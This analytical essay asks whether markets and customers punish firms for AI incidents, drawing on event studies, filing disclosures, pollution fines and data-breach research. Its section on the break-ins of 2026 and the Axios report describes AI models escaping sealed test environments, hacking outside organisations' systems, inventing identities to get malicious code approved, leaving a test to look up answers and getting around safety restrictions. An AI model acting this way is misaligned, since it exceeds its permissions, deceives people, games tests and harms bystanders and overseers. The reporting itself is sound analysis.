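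Even five similar losses might not be typical. Durongkadej and colleagues also found the firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker operating cash flows than firms without them. The incidents may have weakened the firms, but struggling firms may just as possibly have cut corners on AI. Shares in a struggling firm swing widely on any bad news, especially in banking, where firms borrow heavily. If a bank has $100bn of assets and $90bn of debt, its shareholders' stake is worth $10bn, so a loss of 2.1 per cent of its assets reduces that stake by 21 per cent.

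The study also found that the damage spread, and the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 per cent over three days. A loss that small is plausible, but bank shares tend to rise and fall together, so the small number of incidents makes this estimate less reliable too.

### Risks that investors already expect

Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices move less after an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved.

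One explanation is that the warning itself lowered the share price. Suppose a company's annual report raises investors' estimate of the chance of a $100m incident from 10 to 30 per cent. The company loses $20m of market value when it publishes the warning and another $70m if the incident happens. Without the warning, it would have lost $90m on the day of the incident. The total loss is the same, so the company has as much reason to prevent the incident as it would without the warning.

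Companies that issue warnings may also differ from those that don't. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, accounted for 87 per cent of the incidents where the company disclosed the type of risk. If large companies disclose more, their smaller percentage losses could make disclosure appear to limit the damage when the difference is due to size.

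Less reassuringly, investors may simply forgive a company that has mentioned the risk. A sentence in an annual report would then reduce the penalty without making any agent safer. Such sentences are common and often vague. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked the official filings of 21 US companies for a year after 307 AI incidents. General language about AI risk accompanied 278 of the incidents, but it covered both the technology involved and the kind of harm for only 84 of them.

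Some evidence suggests that investors mark down careless firms before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compared companies with low and high ESG scores (ratings of their environmental, social and governance records) over the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. After allowing for how much each firm stood to gain from AI, low scorers did 4 percentage points worse than high scorers. The gap came mainly from the social part of the score, particularly data privacy and security. Option prices also implied a greater risk of large falls for low scorers.

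An expected penalty should make a firm careful, but ChatGPT's release was a single event that affected every company at once, and firms with low ESG scores differ from the rest in many ways. The 4-point gap may also include expected fines and lawsuits. It did not depend on any AI system failing, so it doesn't measure what a failure would cost a firm.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, asked whether investors earn higher returns for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of risk they covered, and estimated how each share moved when coverage of each kind was unexpectedly heavy. Shen then compared the returns of the most and least sensitive shares.

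Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect on share returns. The shares most sensitive to this news earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than the least sensitive, or about 6 to 7 per cent a year, after allowing for other known influences on returns. The coverage peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and US executive orders on AI, so Shen thinks investors were reacting to how clear AI policy was. News about privacy, misuse, and social and environmental harm had no reliable effect, and the method did not measure news about failures of AI systems separately.

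These results are consistent with a reputational penalty. An incident at one company barely affects an investor who owns shares in hundreds, so investors have no reason to demand a higher return for bearing that risk, even though the company at fault could lose a tenth of its value.

### Zillow's houses and General Motors' robotaxis

Companies rarely publish the direct costs of an AI failure. Of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla checked, only four appeared in a filing as a specific event, and only two, from Zillow and General Motors, had a dollar figure.

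Zillow, a US property website, used an algorithm to decide what to pay for houses that it planned to resell. It closed that business in 2021 and wrote down the value of its houses by about $304m, because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to sell them for. This was a trading loss and did not harm the people who had sold their homes to Zillow. They may even have been paid too much, so they had little reason to trust the company less.

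Zillow's shares fell by about a quarter the day after the announcement, which cost shareholders billions of dollars more than the $304m write-down. The difference can't all be attributed to reputational damage, because investors had expected house-buying to become a large business and had just learned that it wouldn't. Some may also have lost faith in the managers' forecasts, but neither the write-down nor the share price shows how much that contributed to the fall.

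In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise stopped its cars across the country. Its owner, General Motors, reported $478m in costs for the suspension and restructuring that followed.

Distrust was a factor here, since California's regulator accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. But the $478m is the cost of halting and shrinking the business after the regulator intervened. It doesn't include lost custom or the profits General Motors might have earned from robotaxis. Nobody can say how many passengers would have stopped using Cruise, because its cars were already off the road.

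| | Zillow | General Motors' Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cost | About $304m | About $478m |
| Main cause | Houses worth less than Zillow had paid | Suspension and restructuring after a crash |
| Part attributed to lost trust | None | None |

Both companies could put a figure on their losses because those losses involved houses, cars, contracts and staff. But accounting rules don't let a firm list a reputation it has built itself as an asset, so it has nothing to write down when that reputation suffers. In Chincholikar and Chawla's sample, the most common kinds of incident were misinformation or harmful content (70 cases) and errors by generative AI (57 cases). No filing specifically mentioned any of these incidents or their legal consequences. Some of them may have driven away customers without the company measuring the loss, though others may have had no financial effect.

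### What "reputation damage" means in RealHarm

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and selected 68 harmful conversations with AI systems for a collection called *RealHarm*. They classified the harm to each deployer as reputation damage, legal liability or financial loss. Reputation damage accounted for almost 90 per cent of the incidents.

The 90 per cent figure is a share of incidents, not of money lost. The researchers gave each incident one label, for the consequence they considered most serious. If nine deployers each lose $10,000 to an embarrassing news story and a tenth pays $5m to settle a lawsuit, reputation is the main harm in 90 per cent of cases but accounts for less than 2 per cent of the losses.

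Le Jeune and colleagues also relied entirely on publicly reported failures, which they say probably influenced the result. They would have missed a leak that the deployer settled in private. They rated severity partly by press coverage, counting criticism in major international media as serious damage. Their label therefore measures visibility more than the penalty *R* in the condition for discipline, because a story can reach millions of people without the firm losing any customers.

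In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a man who was trying to find a parcel and wrote a poem about how bad the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot, and newspapers around the world ran the story. But the shop usually chooses the courier, not the person waiting for the parcel, and the shop probably cares more about price and late deliveries than about a rude chatbot.

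RealHarm classifies its most expensive incident as a financial loss rather than reputational damage. Alphabet's market value fell by $100bn in February 2023 after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in a promotional video. Le Jeune and colleagues say the error contributed to the loss. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been worried that Google was falling behind, without losing trust in its honesty or care.

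Carrier Management (2025) reported that 38 per cent of the large US companies in the S&P 500 listed reputational risk from AI in their annual filings, more than listed any other AI risk. Such warnings are about harm that hasn't happened yet, and they don't estimate what it would cost.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several of the best-known AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Most break-ins happened while the companies were testing how well the models could hack, in settings that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

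TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers the disclosures up to mid-August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth break-in, and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider set of unwanted actions. The Indian Express covers Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

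| Date made public | Company | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Two models escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models entered other organisations' live systems in three separate incidents, one of which went unnoticed for months |
| 5 August | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test |
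| 5 August | Anthropic (reported by the UK's AI Security Institute) | A model invented online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code |
| Early August | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 left its test environment to look up answers |
| By 9 September | Anthropic | Claude broke into a fourth outside system |
| September | Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies |

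OpenAI's models were trying to pass a security test. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment, reached the internet and went to Hugging Face for the answers. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake.

These cases come close to the conditions in which customers and investors should be most likely to punish an AI company for carelessness. The companies or official testers named the models publicly, so visibility was high. The vendors ran most of the tests themselves, so those tests had no separate deployer to share the blame.

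But the victims were mostly bystanders rather than customers. A retailer that rented an agent from OpenAI lost nothing when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It might have worried that its own systems would be next, or concluded that the models were very capable. Switching to a rival would also have offered little safety, because four of the most obvious ones had disclosed similar incidents within three months.

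Meta and Alphabet are publicly traded, but the effect of a single incident on the share price of such a large company is almost impossible to measure. With the daily variation assumed earlier, a share has to fall about 2.9 per cent in a day, relative to its predicted return, for the fall to be statistically significant. For a company worth $2tn, that is $59bn. A reputational penalty of $10bn would far exceed the cost of sealing off a test environment properly, yet an event study of one company on one day would probably not detect it.

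Other AI news makes it harder to isolate the share-price reaction to a disclosure. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares most sensitive to AI news beat the least sensitive by 1.7 per cent in the days after the leading AI companies released new models. A release in the same week as a disclosure could easily cancel out the reaction. The disclosures also came close together, so investors may have partly expected Google's by the time it was announced. And because Alphabet is an investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor, bad news about Claude could lower Alphabet's share price when it might otherwise have raised it.

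OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price that summer, so any reputational damage would have to be measured through their customers and revenue. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts their combined annualised revenue at $100bn by July, just as the disclosures began. Losing customers worth 2 per cent of that would have cost them $2bn a year. But a business growing by 5 per cent a month would replace those sales within a fortnight, and its total revenue would never show a fall. Detecting the loss would require records of how many clients cancelled, cut back or chose a competitor after the news, compared with how many normally do.

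### Anthropic's first day of trading

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, less than six weeks after its last disclosure in the table. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares closed 17 per cent higher that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75tn.

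Investors were still buying Anthropic shares months after they could first read about the break-ins, so the incidents clearly hadn't cut the company off from capital or made its shares unsellable. They could still have led to a lesser but very large penalty.

The 17 per cent rise compares the closing price with the price at which Anthropic sold the shares. Both prices were set after the incidents became public, so any damage would have lowered both. Suppose the break-ins had reduced the company's value by 5 per cent. Without them, the shares might have sold at about $87 and closed at about $102, which is also a rise of 17 per cent, even though the company would have been worth about $1.84tn, or $92bn more. New shares often rise on their first day anyway, because companies tend to price them slightly low to be sure of selling them all.

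An event study would need a price for Anthropic just before each disclosure, and there wasn't one. Private funding rounds valued the company only occasionally, and its products, revenue and competitors all changed between rounds. Comparing the November valuation with an earlier one would mix the effect of the incidents with everything else that had happened, most of which probably raised the valuation.

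Later trading has not made the cost any easier to see either. The shares fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026). The company's market value had risen by more than $600bn in about a week and a half, roughly seven times the $92bn penalty in the example.

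## Harm to outsiders and incidents nobody hears about

Most of the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 were bystanders that did no business with the company responsible, so they had none to withdraw. Jonathan Karpoff and his co-authors have argued since the 1990s that markets punish this kind of harm much less than harm to a firm's trading partners. If a firm cheats its customers, suppliers or investors, they will demand better terms next time or go elsewhere. If it harms people it never trades with, its trading partners have no reason of their own to change anything, so the firm loses little beyond legal penalties and damages.

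### Polluters and their fines

Pollution is a good test of this view because the people who live near a factory rarely buy what it makes. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, covers a sample of 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Over the two days around the first press report, shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent if the report was of an allegation and 1.58 per cent if it was of formal charges. Where penalties were known, the average fine or damages award was $13.2m, and the average bill for cleaning up and complying with the law was $93.6m.

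Those legal penalties averaged 2.26 per cent of a violator's market value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62 per cent. Subtracting the penalties from the loss therefore gives a negative estimate of reputational damage, probably because some cases first reached the press at settlement, when investors may already have guessed the cost. Without those cases, reputation accounts for about a fifth of the loss, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

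Share prices fell more when fines and damages awards were bigger, but the type of harm and the cost of the clean-up made no detectable difference. Investors apparently cared much more about what the harm would cost the firm than about what the harm was. All the cases came from one newspaper, which presumably picked the most newsworthy ones, so a reputational penalty should have been easier to find.

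Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same results, then applied it to newer data. In the newer data, share prices fell less, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant. Legal penalties, the main deterrent to pollution, had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the firms' value, so they deterred the average offender less.

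### Forty British penalties

US cases often last for years, with several announcements and then private lawsuits, which makes the reputational part of a loss hard to isolate. It was much easier to isolate in Britain between 2001 and 2011, because financial regulators usually said nothing until an investigation was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, and investors rarely sued afterwards.

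Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 of these announcements, 83 of which concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else had happened to the firm, which left 40. In 26 of these, the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had wronged outsiders, for instance by neglecting its checks against money laundering.

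| Average, as a share of the firm's value | Customers or investors wronged | Outsiders wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price change over three days | −2.62% | +0.24%, not significant |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Change left after fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43%, not significant |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41 per cent of the firm's value, about five times fines and compensation together (0.27 per cent). Armour and colleagues describe reputational losses as nearly nine times the size of fines, which is roughly right for fines alone (0.15 per cent). They suggest that shares rose slightly in cases of harm to outsiders because investors were relieved that the regulator had not found the firm cheating its customers.

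Fourteen cases are too few to establish that markets ignore harm to outsiders. The usual margin of error runs from a reputational loss of about 1.8 per cent to a gain of about 2.7 per cent. Half of the 14 were failures to report financial transactions correctly, where it is hard to identify a victim. Customers might react differently to an agent that shut down a hospital's computers. There is better evidence for the gap between the two groups than for zero reputational loss in the cases that harmed outsiders. The gap is statistically significant, and about half of it remains after allowing for differences in the firms' size and industry, the payment, and whether the case came before or after the 2007 financial crisis.

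In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against outsiders, because the market adds no penalty in those cases. Regulators in their sample set somewhat higher fines for such wrongs, but the firms paid less in total because outsiders received no compensation.

If the shoe retailer's agent harmed only bystanders, and the retailer suffered no reputational penalty for it, legal and other direct costs would have to reach $20m per incident, instead of $11m, before the retailer would pay for its precaution.

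### Do customers care about strangers?

Some people boycott firms over harm that didn't affect them, and some investors won't hold shares in polluters. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites four studies as signs that investors may penalise firms that reveal a poor environmental record. But one of the four is the paper by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, in which the expected legal bill explained most of the penalty.

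Mirova points out that the original pollution data end in 2000, before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, which may have strengthened the market's reaction since. The newer data that Brady and colleagues used do not show a stronger reaction on average, though the average could hide a few incidents that caused real outrage.

Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a more promising example. The exhaust fumes harmed people who had never bought a Volkswagen, and buyers turned away even from other German brands. But Volkswagen had also deceived its own customers, so nobody knows how many buyers left because of the harm to others.

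Customers may react to an AI vendor's harm to outsiders more out of self-interest than sympathy. A business that rents an AI agent may be running the same model that broke into a stranger's systems, so it has good reason to wonder what the model would do inside its own. When a paint factory poisons a river, by contrast, its customers learn nothing about the paint. Harm to outsiders could therefore damage an AI vendor's reputation more than a polluter's, in which case the pollution studies would underestimate the reputational penalty for AI vendors.

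They could also be too optimistic. An agent sometimes harms outsiders because it is working hard for its client, and the client may be pleased with it.

### Two dollars each

The retailer might let an agent plan its deliveries, and the agent might find that vans finish their rounds sooner if they stop in the traffic lane. If this delays a million other drivers by four minutes each over a year, and their time is worth $30 an hour, each driver loses $2 and together they lose $2m. Making the agent send vans to proper parking spaces would cost the retailer $50,000 a year in slower deliveries, a fortieth of what it would save the other drivers.

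None of those drivers has much reason to complain. Complaining would take ten minutes of a driver's time, worth $5, which is more than twice what the driver lost. The drivers also don't know which van caused the jam, let alone that an AI agent sent it there. The retailer's customers are happy because their shoes arrive earlier. If one person had lost the whole $2m, that person would have hired a lawyer and perhaps called a newspaper.

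A human dispatcher with the same bad idea would probably apply it at one depot, where a colleague might object, while an agent can apply it in every city on the same morning. Even the retailer may not notice, because its records show only that deliveries have become faster.

This kind of harm therefore has a small *R* and low visibility. Lawyers can combine small claims in a class action, but only after someone notices the pattern.

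### What firms tell their investors

The firm is often best placed to notice an incident. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how often listed companies mention AI incidents in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Allmendinger and colleagues sorted their 1,901 incidents into 24 types of risk. They checked whether the company's filings had mentioned that type of risk before the incident, and whether the next filing did. In 950 cases, or half, the company mentioned it neither before nor after. In 845 it mentioned it both before and after, in 99 only after, and in seven only before.

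In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no risk of that type before or afterwards.

Companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Only 1 per cent of these wider harms matched an earlier warning, compared with the roughly 29 per cent expected by chance if warnings were unrelated to the kind of harm. Disclosure was also rarer when the harm was more widespread. Filings never mentioned the type of risk in 41 per cent of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations,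 53 per cent of those that harmed groups and 78 per cent of those that harmed society.

Companies that had only deployed the system had disclosed the type of risk in advance in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for companies that had supplied it. Allmendinger and colleagues think deployers may rely on general warnings about product defects. A vendor can also change a system without telling the firms that use it, which makes specific warnings harder to write.

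Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But the test is generous, because a general sentence about a company's AI can count as a warning. In nearly nine out of ten of the 845 cases, the company left the passage in its filings unchanged after the incident or reworded it without adding anything about the risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, fewer than 2 per cent.

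Chincholikar and Chawla applied a stricter test, checking whether the filings mentioned the incident itself. Only four of their 307 incidents passed. For three more, the filings mentioned a lawsuit or another legal consequence. To check their keyword search, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the remaining incidents and found no missed mentions. Only two of the 42 severe incidents were among these seven, but seven cases are too few to show whether severity affects the chance that a company mentions an incident.

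Neither study shows that a company broke the law. US companies have to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. At the largest companies, lawyers could reasonably decide that an incident that costs $100m is not material.

The studies don't show what the incidents cost either. A company may have kept quiet because the incident cost it nothing, or it may have lost money and never disclosed it. Allmendinger and colleagues observed only the filings, so they can't tell which happened.

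The studies also do not measure visibility. Both teams took their incidents from public databases that rely heavily on the press, so people outside the company already knew about every one. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search company blogs or ordinary press releases, where companies may have admitted some of these incidents. Anthropic, for example, described its models' break-ins on its own website.

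The studies show that the public would learn of few incidents if it had to rely on companies' filings. Companies themselves reported only 1.7 per cent of incidents. If the public learned of only that share, the retailer's precaution would save it about $6,000 a year in expected reputational damage, instead of $180,000.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose a dedicated item for AI incidents, like the existing one for cyberattacks, on Form 8-K, which US companies use to report important events between their regular filings. They also want large private firms to lose some of their exemptions from public reporting. This matters because Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI, which is still private, to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. But companies would still report only what is material to investors. The retailer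 would not have to report the $2m of traffic jams caused by its delivery agent, because they cost the retailer nothing.

### Tens of thousands of unexplained episodes

Press-based databases can't include incidents that no journalist has heard about. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 26 September 2026, gives a rough idea of how many there might be. It cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had got around safety restrictions, escaped from test environments and hijacked websites, or had tried to. Many of the cases were not yet public.

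According to Mills, most of these cases are not known to have caused real-world harm. Some attempts failed, and some took place in tests where the companies were deliberately provoking their models to misbehave. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. In one test with a task that could not be completed without escaping, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs, which would amount to 15,000 attempts in a million runs.

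Comparing these tens of thousands of episodes with the 9,001 incidents in the public databases therefore doesn't show that the public hears about only a fraction of the harm. But if there were 30,000 episodes and 1 per cent did some damage, there would be 300 incidents, far more than the companies have described in public. The known cases include OpenAI agents that breached an Australian government website and leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, who can at least cancel their subscriptions.

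### Who gets to read the reports

Governments have begun to require developers to report the most serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes this difference as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over New York's law (*New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*).

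Under the New York law, as published in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a developer from delaying the deadline indefinitely by putting off its conclusion. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

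According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the duty to report applies to every developer of a frontier model, including those with annual revenue below $500m, which are exempt from the law's other main duties. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes the loss of control of a model, or the theft of its underlying code and data, if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage. Many of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not have met these thresholds.

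The public will see very little of what developers report. New York exempts the reports, and any copies the state shares with other government bodies, from its public-records law. From 2028, the state's AI office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that anonymizes and aggregates the incidents. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out.

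There are reasons to keep incident reports secret. A report may explain how to attack a model, and a developer that expects every report to make headlines will be tempted to decide that nothing reportable happened. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other fields in which confidential or non-punitive reporting channels affected how many incidents became known. Some proposals would let more officials read the reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators. That might help regulators in other states spot a dangerous model, but customers would be no better able to avoid it.

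None of these rules covers the shoe retailer and its refund agent. Data-breach laws might require the retailer to tell customers about the leaked addresses, but no comparable rule requires it to tell anyone about the honest claims its agent turned down.

The British regulators in Armour, Mayer and Polo's study also kept their investigations secret, but when an investigation ended they published the firm's name, a summary of what it had done and the amount it would pay. Customers and investors could then respond to that firm. If New York's yearly report counted twelve incidents without naming anyone, a retailer choosing a vendor would learn only that some vendors had failed. It might trust all of them a little less, including the most careful.

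## Whether customers leave and how long they remember

Americans already distrust AI companies as a group. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for the website Our World in Data, and more people were negative than positive about AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly.

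Companies that use AI do no better. Another Pew survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about six in ten adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27 per cent trust businesses to use it responsibly. Opinion is warmer elsewhere. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found more optimism than concern across 37 countries, though people in Western countries worried a good deal.

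Yet Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows use rising from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in February 2026. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 per cent in a year. Younger adults use chatbots most, even though those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm them and society.

Reputational damage drives customers away only if they trust the firm less than the alternatives. If shoppers rate every shoe shop's refund agent 3 out of 10 for trustworthiness, they will choose a shop for its shoes and prices. A retailer that pays for a safety check won't attract more customers if shoppers still rate its agent a 3.

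General distrust can still hurt the industry. About half of US adults never use a chatbot, and many of them give data privacy or accuracy as a major reason, so use might have grown even faster if people trusted AI more. Distrust can also affect firms through politics. About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. If politicians respond with regulation, careful firms will have to comply along with careless ones.

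### What customers do after a breach

People also say they would punish a particular firm more harshly than they seem to in practice. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 US consumers, over 60 per cent said they would probably stop shopping at a retailer after a data breach (Chain Store Age, *Here's how consumers respond to a retailer data breach*). The survey came from Cyberint, a security company that benefits when retailers worry about breaches.

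Several researchers have studied what customers did after data breaches. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) uses one retailer's records of individual purchases. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) studies a food-delivery platform in India. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines sales at Home Depot, a US chain of home-improvement shops, after hackers stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. *When the Data Are Out* (Turjeman and Feinberg, 2024) follows users of a website for people seeking extramarital affairs.

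| Study | Comparison | Change after the news | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janakiraman and colleagues | Customers whose data were stolen and customers whose data were not | Significant fall in spending | A few months |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Digital payments and cash payments | Digital payments down 9% relative to cash | Gone three months later |
| Hydari and colleagues | Home Depot shops with and without a rival nearby | No fall in sales detected | Data end about ten weeks after the news |
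| Turjeman and Feinberg | Users who had joined earlier, at the same stage of membership | By the third week, share searching down 3.4 percentage points and share sending messages down 1.9 | Data end after three weeks |

The "few months" in the first row comes from the review of this research in *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?* (Schlackl and Pethig, 2024). Some of the spending also stayed with the retailer, because customers moved from the breached sales channel to its other channels. Regular customers cut back least. The study could have missed some of the damage. Customers whose data were safe may also have heard the news and cut back, which would make the gap between them and the customers whose data were breached smaller than the retailer's real loss.

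The Indian result is less severe than the 9 per cent figure suggests, because customers who switched from digital payment to cash still ordered food through the platform. The breach had only a weak, brief effect on how many customers left. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even less effect.

Hydari and colleagues reasoned that customers can punish Home Depot only if they have somewhere else to go. They compared 188 Home Depot shops within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that had no Lowe's that close. The data covered debit-card purchases processed by one large bank, so the data should have picked up customers who were afraid to use their cards. The estimated effect on sales was zero, but the usual margin of error includes a fall of about 16 per cent. The estimate for visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5 per cent relative to shops without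 a nearby rival.

The users of the affair website had far more to lose than shoppers. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) describes a sample of 43,000 paying American men, two-thirds of them married or otherwise attached. It also reports that the hackers had taken details that could identify them. In the first week, the share who deleted photos rose by 2.8 percentage points. Roughly three in ten users searched the site in a given week, so the 3.4-point fall in searching was a relative drop of about a tenth.

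Turjeman and Feinberg saw hints that users' behavior was returning to normal by the third week, but their figures only modestly support this. Photo deletions had returned to normal, which is to be expected once worried users have deleted their photos. Messaging had recovered by half a percentage point since the second week, and searching hadn't recovered at all.

Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* tracks a hospitality company after it exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

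Measures of a firm's brand show a similar pattern, except after the worst breaches. Makridis (2021), in *Do Data Breaches Damage Reputation?*, studied 45 companies between 2002 and 2018 and found that only the largest and most prominent breaches damaged a company's reputation, by 5 to 9 per cent.

### Avoiding the agent but keeping the shop

An AI agent is also a channel. If the shoe retailer's refund agent wrongly rejects a claim, the shopper can phone and ask for a person. A shopper who gets the money back that way may still buy shoes there, even if they never trust the agent again.

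People can be quick to give up on a machine that makes mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let volunteers choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Choosing between forecasters differs from dealing with an agent in 2026, and people who use chatbots every day may be more forgiving. But if shoppers react the same way, the retailer can keep most of them by putting human clerks back on refunds. The retailer would then have to pay the clerks' wages, and its vendor may lose a client.

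Compensation can also win people back. Claims Journal (2014) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 338 Target customers just after the 2013 breach and again after the company had tried to make amends. Customers reacted well to a 10 per cent discount, but the researchers warned managers against responding with money alone. A discount may shorten the reputational penalty without making the next incident less likely.

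### Why customers come back

In 2018, newspapers revealed that a quiz app had collected data on 87 million Facebook users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook then set up a page where users could check whether their data had been collected. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 380 users just before the page went up and again about two weeks later. By then, 104 of them had learned that they were victims.

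Relative to the other users, victims' trust in Facebook fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and their intention to keep using it fell by 0.24 points. Six months later, among the 183 people who answered a third survey, the two groups no longer differed. Both groups' trust may have been lower than usual throughout, however, because the scandal broke before the first survey.

The victims who planned to use Facebook less were mainly those who had logged into the quiz app themselves. Finding out about the leak had no detectable effect on the plans of those whose data leaked through a friend. Leaving a social network means leaving one's friends behind, and a follow-up experiment with 653 people suggests that this affects opinions as well as behaviour. People who felt stuck on a fictitious network had a higher opinion of it after a breach, apparently because that made it easier to justify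 staying.

Even when leaving is easy, customers may gain too little from it to bother. Suppose a careless shop has a 5 per cent chance of leaking a shopper's address each year and a careful one has a 3 per cent chance. If a leak causes the shopper $50 worth of lost time and worry, the careful shop is worth an extra $1 a year (0.02 × $50). A $10 voucher from the careless shop is worth more than that, so a shopper may stay even if they remember a past leak.

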